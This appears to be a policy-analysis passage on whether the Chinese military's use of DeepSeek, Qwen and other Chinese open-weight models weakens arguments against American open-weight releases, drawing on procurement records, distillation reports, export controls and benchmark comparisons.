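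In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek's help to China's military and intelligence services went "above and beyond open-source access". One of the official's three main grounds was that procurement records for the PLA and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Haver had published the same figure a week earlier and warned that it counted several mentions of the same documents. The figure is evidence of demand for DeepSeek, but it doesn't show what the company itself did.

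The official also alleged that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. This is plausible because Chinese law obliges companies to hand over data when the government asks, but it concerns people who use DeepSeek's online service, not units that run the weights themselves. Third, the official said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. That would clearly count as support for the military, but the official named no institution, contract or service. The spokesperson's statement to Reuters in October 2025 repeated the June accusation almost word for word, so it should not count as separate evidence. The department may have classified proof, but it has not published evidence for its accusations.

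Later American action against DeepSeek adds little evidence on this point. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, accused DeepSeek of spying, stealing and evading export controls. The ban protects American networks, and an agency could reasonably want it even if DeepSeek had never dealt with the PLA.

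Alibaba's case is different because the US Defense Department added it to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, which bars it from Pentagon contracts. The department's stated reason was that Alibaba contributes to China's defence industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military*. Alibaba replied that it was neither a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", a reference to Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military ends.

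Affiliation with a ministry that oversees most of Chinese industry is weak evidence of military support. The Pentagon gave the same reason for listing the carmaker BYD, and that reason has nothing to do with Qwen. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington research institute, told The Wire China (2026) that there was "no explanation for what affiliated means". The list also does not measure PLA demand for a company's models. DeepSeek is not among the 188 companies listed, although members of Congress had pushed for its inclusion and PLA notices from 2025 name its models far more often than Qwen.

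The best public evidence of direct contact concerns Zhipu, the Beijing company behind GLM, rather than DeepSeek or Alibaba. In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the two House committees wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understood the bureau's work to include electronic eavesdropping and cyber espionage. According to IANS, they had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement.

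The visits are suggestive because a cyber unit can download a model without going to Zhipu's offices. The unit would also have reason to be interested in Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee report that NIST, the American standards agency, called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber operations. The visitors may have wanted technical help or an early look at unpublished work, but they may also have come for a sales demonstration or a security inspection. The chairmen did not say what anyone discussed.

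## Does Chinese use of domestic models weaken the case against American open releases?

The case against American open releases rested on three premises: the PLA uses American open-weight models, it has no equally good alternative, and keeping the weights closed would deny it the capability. PLA requests for DeepSeek and Qwen bear most directly on the second premise, which depends on how much an American release would add to what Chinese companies already publish.

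### What a release adds

How much a release helps a user depends on the best alternative the user already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military has 100 tasks for a language model and the best Chinese model can do 60 of them. An American open model would add little if it could do only two more of those tasks, but a lot if it could do 20 more.

Overall scores can understate the benefit of an American release. A military can run both models, so an American model that did only 55 tasks would still add ten if the Chinese model failed at ten of them. Small additions can also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. If an American release does 62 tasks, a Chinese company builds on it to reach 64, and the next American release does 66, each American release adds only two. But the military has gone from 60 tasks to 66, and American releases may have caused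 much of the rise.

Developers sometimes judge their own open releases against Chinese models that are already available. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) tested whether the model would advance what attackers could do in biology and cyber operations. The open-weight models it used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But most evaluations still do not measure open-weight models systematically against such baselines, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Public benchmarks also do not cover the PLA's own tasks, so evaluators have to use general ones instead.

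### Premise 1: the PLA uses American open-weight models

ChatBIT and the other Llama papers support this premise for researchers in 2023 and 2024. Later evidence is thinner. None of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick or IANS describe specifies an American model by name, but one probably specifies one under a Chinese name.

The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B" on them. It was researching electromagnetic and infrared characterisation, which probably means modelling how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

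"DeepSeek-70B" is probably one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek published alongside R1. The company made them by fine-tuning other companies' open models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek's description, reproduced on DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* page, lists Meta's Llama 3.3 as the base of the 70-billion-parameter version.

Judging by the name and size, the laboratory probably meant this model. The only other candidate is DeepSeek's first large language model, from 2023, which had 67 billion weights. A laboratory ordering expensive chips in 2025 was unlikely to choose it over a newer and much stronger model of exactly the right size.

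The number of chips suggests the laboratory may have wanted to retrain the models as well as run them. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights need 140 gigabytes of memory, which two H100s can hold. Fully fine-tuning a model of that size usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The close fit may be a coincidence, since H100s usually come in servers of eight and the laboratory may have wanted two servers. But if it planned to retrain the models on its own machines, it needed published weights.

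So the premise probably still held in 2025, although a search of PLA notices for the word "Llama" would have missed this case.

### Premise 2: the PLA has no equally good alternative

By late 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on 3 December using an Artificial Analysis index designed to track models over time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, released two days before the comparison, scored 323. Closed American models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier, so the two open models were about three months apart.

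Amazon (2026) published more detailed results when it released Ergo. The table combines them with Raschka's figures.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | Ergo (American, open) | Best closed American model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 337 | 323 | 368 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| AutomationBench-AA (automated work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
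| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 67.9 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

In the table, Ergo beats Kimi only on Amazon's own tasks, which Amazon chose and ran. Amazon also ranks Ergo first among open-weight models on FrontierSWE v2, another coding test. Ergo might therefore help the PLA with some jobs, but overall it adds little to what Chinese companies already offer. Before Ergo came out, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee had similarly found in a November report that no American open-weight model was both good enough and cheap enough to compete with the Chinese ones.

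The PLA's requests support the same conclusion, since they name DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese models. They would be weaker evidence on their own, because Beijing wants algorithmic sovereignty, so units have a reason to ask for a Chinese model even when an American one is better. But the benchmark results make it unlikely that the PLA loses much by following this policy.

Critics of open releases can reply that the Chinese alternatives rest partly on American work. The clearest example is "DeepSeek-70B", which is built on Llama, but even there the American part may matter little. DeepSeek gave the same training to a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports results for both. The Llama version scored 70.0 percent to the Qwen version's 72.6 on a mathematics competition, 65.2 to 62.1 on difficult science questions, and 57.5 to 57.2 on a programming test. None of these tests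 measures radar modelling, but they suggest that without Llama the laboratory could have used a Chinese base less than half the size with little loss in performance.

The rest of the American contribution comes mostly through other channels. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained their models on American-designed chips and reportedly distilled American models. The House chairmen go further, writing that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They mainly mean closed models, such as Claude. If the chairmen are right, this is a reason to protect closed models and restrict chips, but it has little bearing on whether Meta or Amazon should publish weights.

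They may also overstate it. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories teach models to reason, but attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He argues that stopping the large-scale copying of American models would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

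A stronger reply is that a future American open model far ahead of the Chinese ones would add a great deal to what Chinese models already offer, and the PLA would probably find a way to use it. PLA units still request Nvidia chips despite the official preference for Huawei's. A Chinese company could also fine-tune the American model and publish the result under its own name, as DeepSeek did with Llama 3.3 the month after Meta released it. A PLA buyer could then get the American capability while appearing to choose a domestic product.

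The best closed models give an idea of how large that benefit could be. On Amazon's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 27 points more than Kimi. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models are ahead again, cites another Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi 47. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Kimi ranked fourth on the previous version of this index and twelfth after Artificial Analysis made it harder in late October. Qi thinks the harder tests exposed weaknesses that the older ones had missed. That seems likely, because the new version gives more weight to long, realistic work and uses more questions that developers cannot see in advance.

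No American company publishes the weights of models at that level. The premise is therefore false for the American open-weight models that existed in late 2026, but it would become true again if a company released the weights of a model like Fable 5.2.

### Premise 3: keeping the weights closed would deny the PLA the capability

The main evidence against this premise is *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report from July 2026 that reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It found military-linked researchers training their own systems on the outputs of closed American models.

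Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a fuller copy of the story, gives examples. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted a tool to summarise software code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and moderation.

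The Jamestown Foundation, which supplied much of the research, published its own account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). It says Unit 96941 reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. For this one task, then, the unit lost very little because OpenAI kept GPT-3.5's weights private.

The count of more than 80 papers is not a count of military uses of American models. Distillation is also an ordinary way to make a large model small enough for a cheap device. One of the papers, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, describes shrinking an image-processing model to run on a drone, and Reuters named no American model in that work. Cheung writes that most research on distillation for public security appears to use Chinese models.

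The American models in these examples were also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. Cheung reasonably warns that military researchers may since have moved on to newer models, because Chinese journals often publish one to two years after the work was done, but this lag is not evidence that they have.

A distilled model learns only part of what its teacher can do. A model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries of code becomes good at summarising code, not at everything GPT-3.5 could do. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system". Cheung considers distillation a serious problem but calls its role in China's AI industry "not decisive".

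A closed provider can also refuse users. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. The researchers at the North University of China still obtained Claude's outputs, but a provider that discovers such use can end it, whereas Meta could do nothing about ChatBIT. The US government can intervene as well. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. This disrupted service for customers, but nobody could have switched off a model whose weights were already public.

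Large-scale distillation by Chinese companies weakens this premise more than the military papers do. If a company copies much of a closed American model's ability and publishes the result, the PLA can download it without contacting an American server. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot denied the accusation.

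Chinese models pose a problem for critics of open releases whether or not they depend on American ones. If they owe most of their ability to closed American models, keeping weights private has not kept that ability from China. If they owe little, Chinese companies can build good models themselves, and the PLA can use those instead of American ones. The critics' best answer is that keeping weights private delays China. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the public 64 days after a closed American model had matched its score, and the lead seems longer on harder tests. Publishing the American weights would have removed that delay.

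### If Beijing stopped open releases

Llama's critics said in 2024 that a company that publishes its weights makes them available to every military, and the PLA's use of DeepSeek confirms that part of their argument. Meta's licence prohibited military use and DeepSeek's does not, but the PLA could download both models. The PLA's use of DeepSeek also weakens the claim that American releases give it something it can't get elsewhere, because a company in Hangzhou published a model it wanted to use.

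That supply depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work, so it might be fragile. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop them but has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. The House chairmen report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

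Such a ban would barely affect the PLA's access. The PLA would keep every model it had already downloaded, and it could buy new ones under contract, with the developer installing the weights on a military network instead of posting them online. Few Chinese companies could refuse. The PLA would lose some convenience, because the small contractors that now build tools on free models would need the developer's permission, as would units that wanted to try a new model.

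A Chinese ban on open-weight releases would hurt foreign users much more than the PLA. For an army with no capable AI companies at home, an American open-weight model might become the best one available, and its added benefit would rise sharply. The PLA's best alternative would still be a Chinese model. The ban would therefore strengthen the case for restricting American releases as protection against other militaries, but not against China's.

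### What commentators now propose

In 2024 McCaul used ChatBIT to argue for the ENFORCE Act and its new export powers. By November 2026 two other Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted more American open-weight models. Their report includes recommendations headed "Build the American Alternative". They asked the Trump administration to give American developers of these models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

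The chairmen are mainly concerned about American companies' dependence on Chinese models, rather than what the PLA can download. But the PLA can also download any model that Airbnb can run on its own servers. Their proposal makes sense if such a model would add little to what the PLA already has, or if the commercial and security gains outweigh the benefit to the PLA.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain with the leading American laboratories, which do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. That evaluation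 would be well suited to measuring added benefit. However, a fixed schedule could undermine it by pressuring laboratories to publish a model that was still far ahead of the Chinese ones.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also suggests that closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. He expects American researchers to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove. If they succeed, the PLA would get less from an American release than from an equally capable Chinese model. But safeguards against helping with bioweapons or hacking would not stop a staff officer from using the American model to translate documents or plan logistics.

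Others focus on channels that release policy does not affect. Fedasiuk would sanction Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud against American companies but leave distillation itself legal, since American laboratories use it too and a ban would be unenforceable. McFaul and Bresnick want to restrict China's access to chips. For the May 2025 laboratory, chip restrictions would probably have mattered more than withholding Llama, because the laboratory had a close Chinese substitute for Llama but only weaker ones for its H100s. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control once the weights are public.

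Limits on the most capable releases still have support. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would base precautions on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that outperformed them would need the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts expect governments to go further and ban open-weight models "before too long", though he considers a ban a mistake.

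Such limits have the most to offer in cyber operations, where they are also hardest to sustain. The House chairmen write that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. Withholding Mythos Preview's weights did not keep that level of ability from the PLA for long, but it gave defenders several months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable model.
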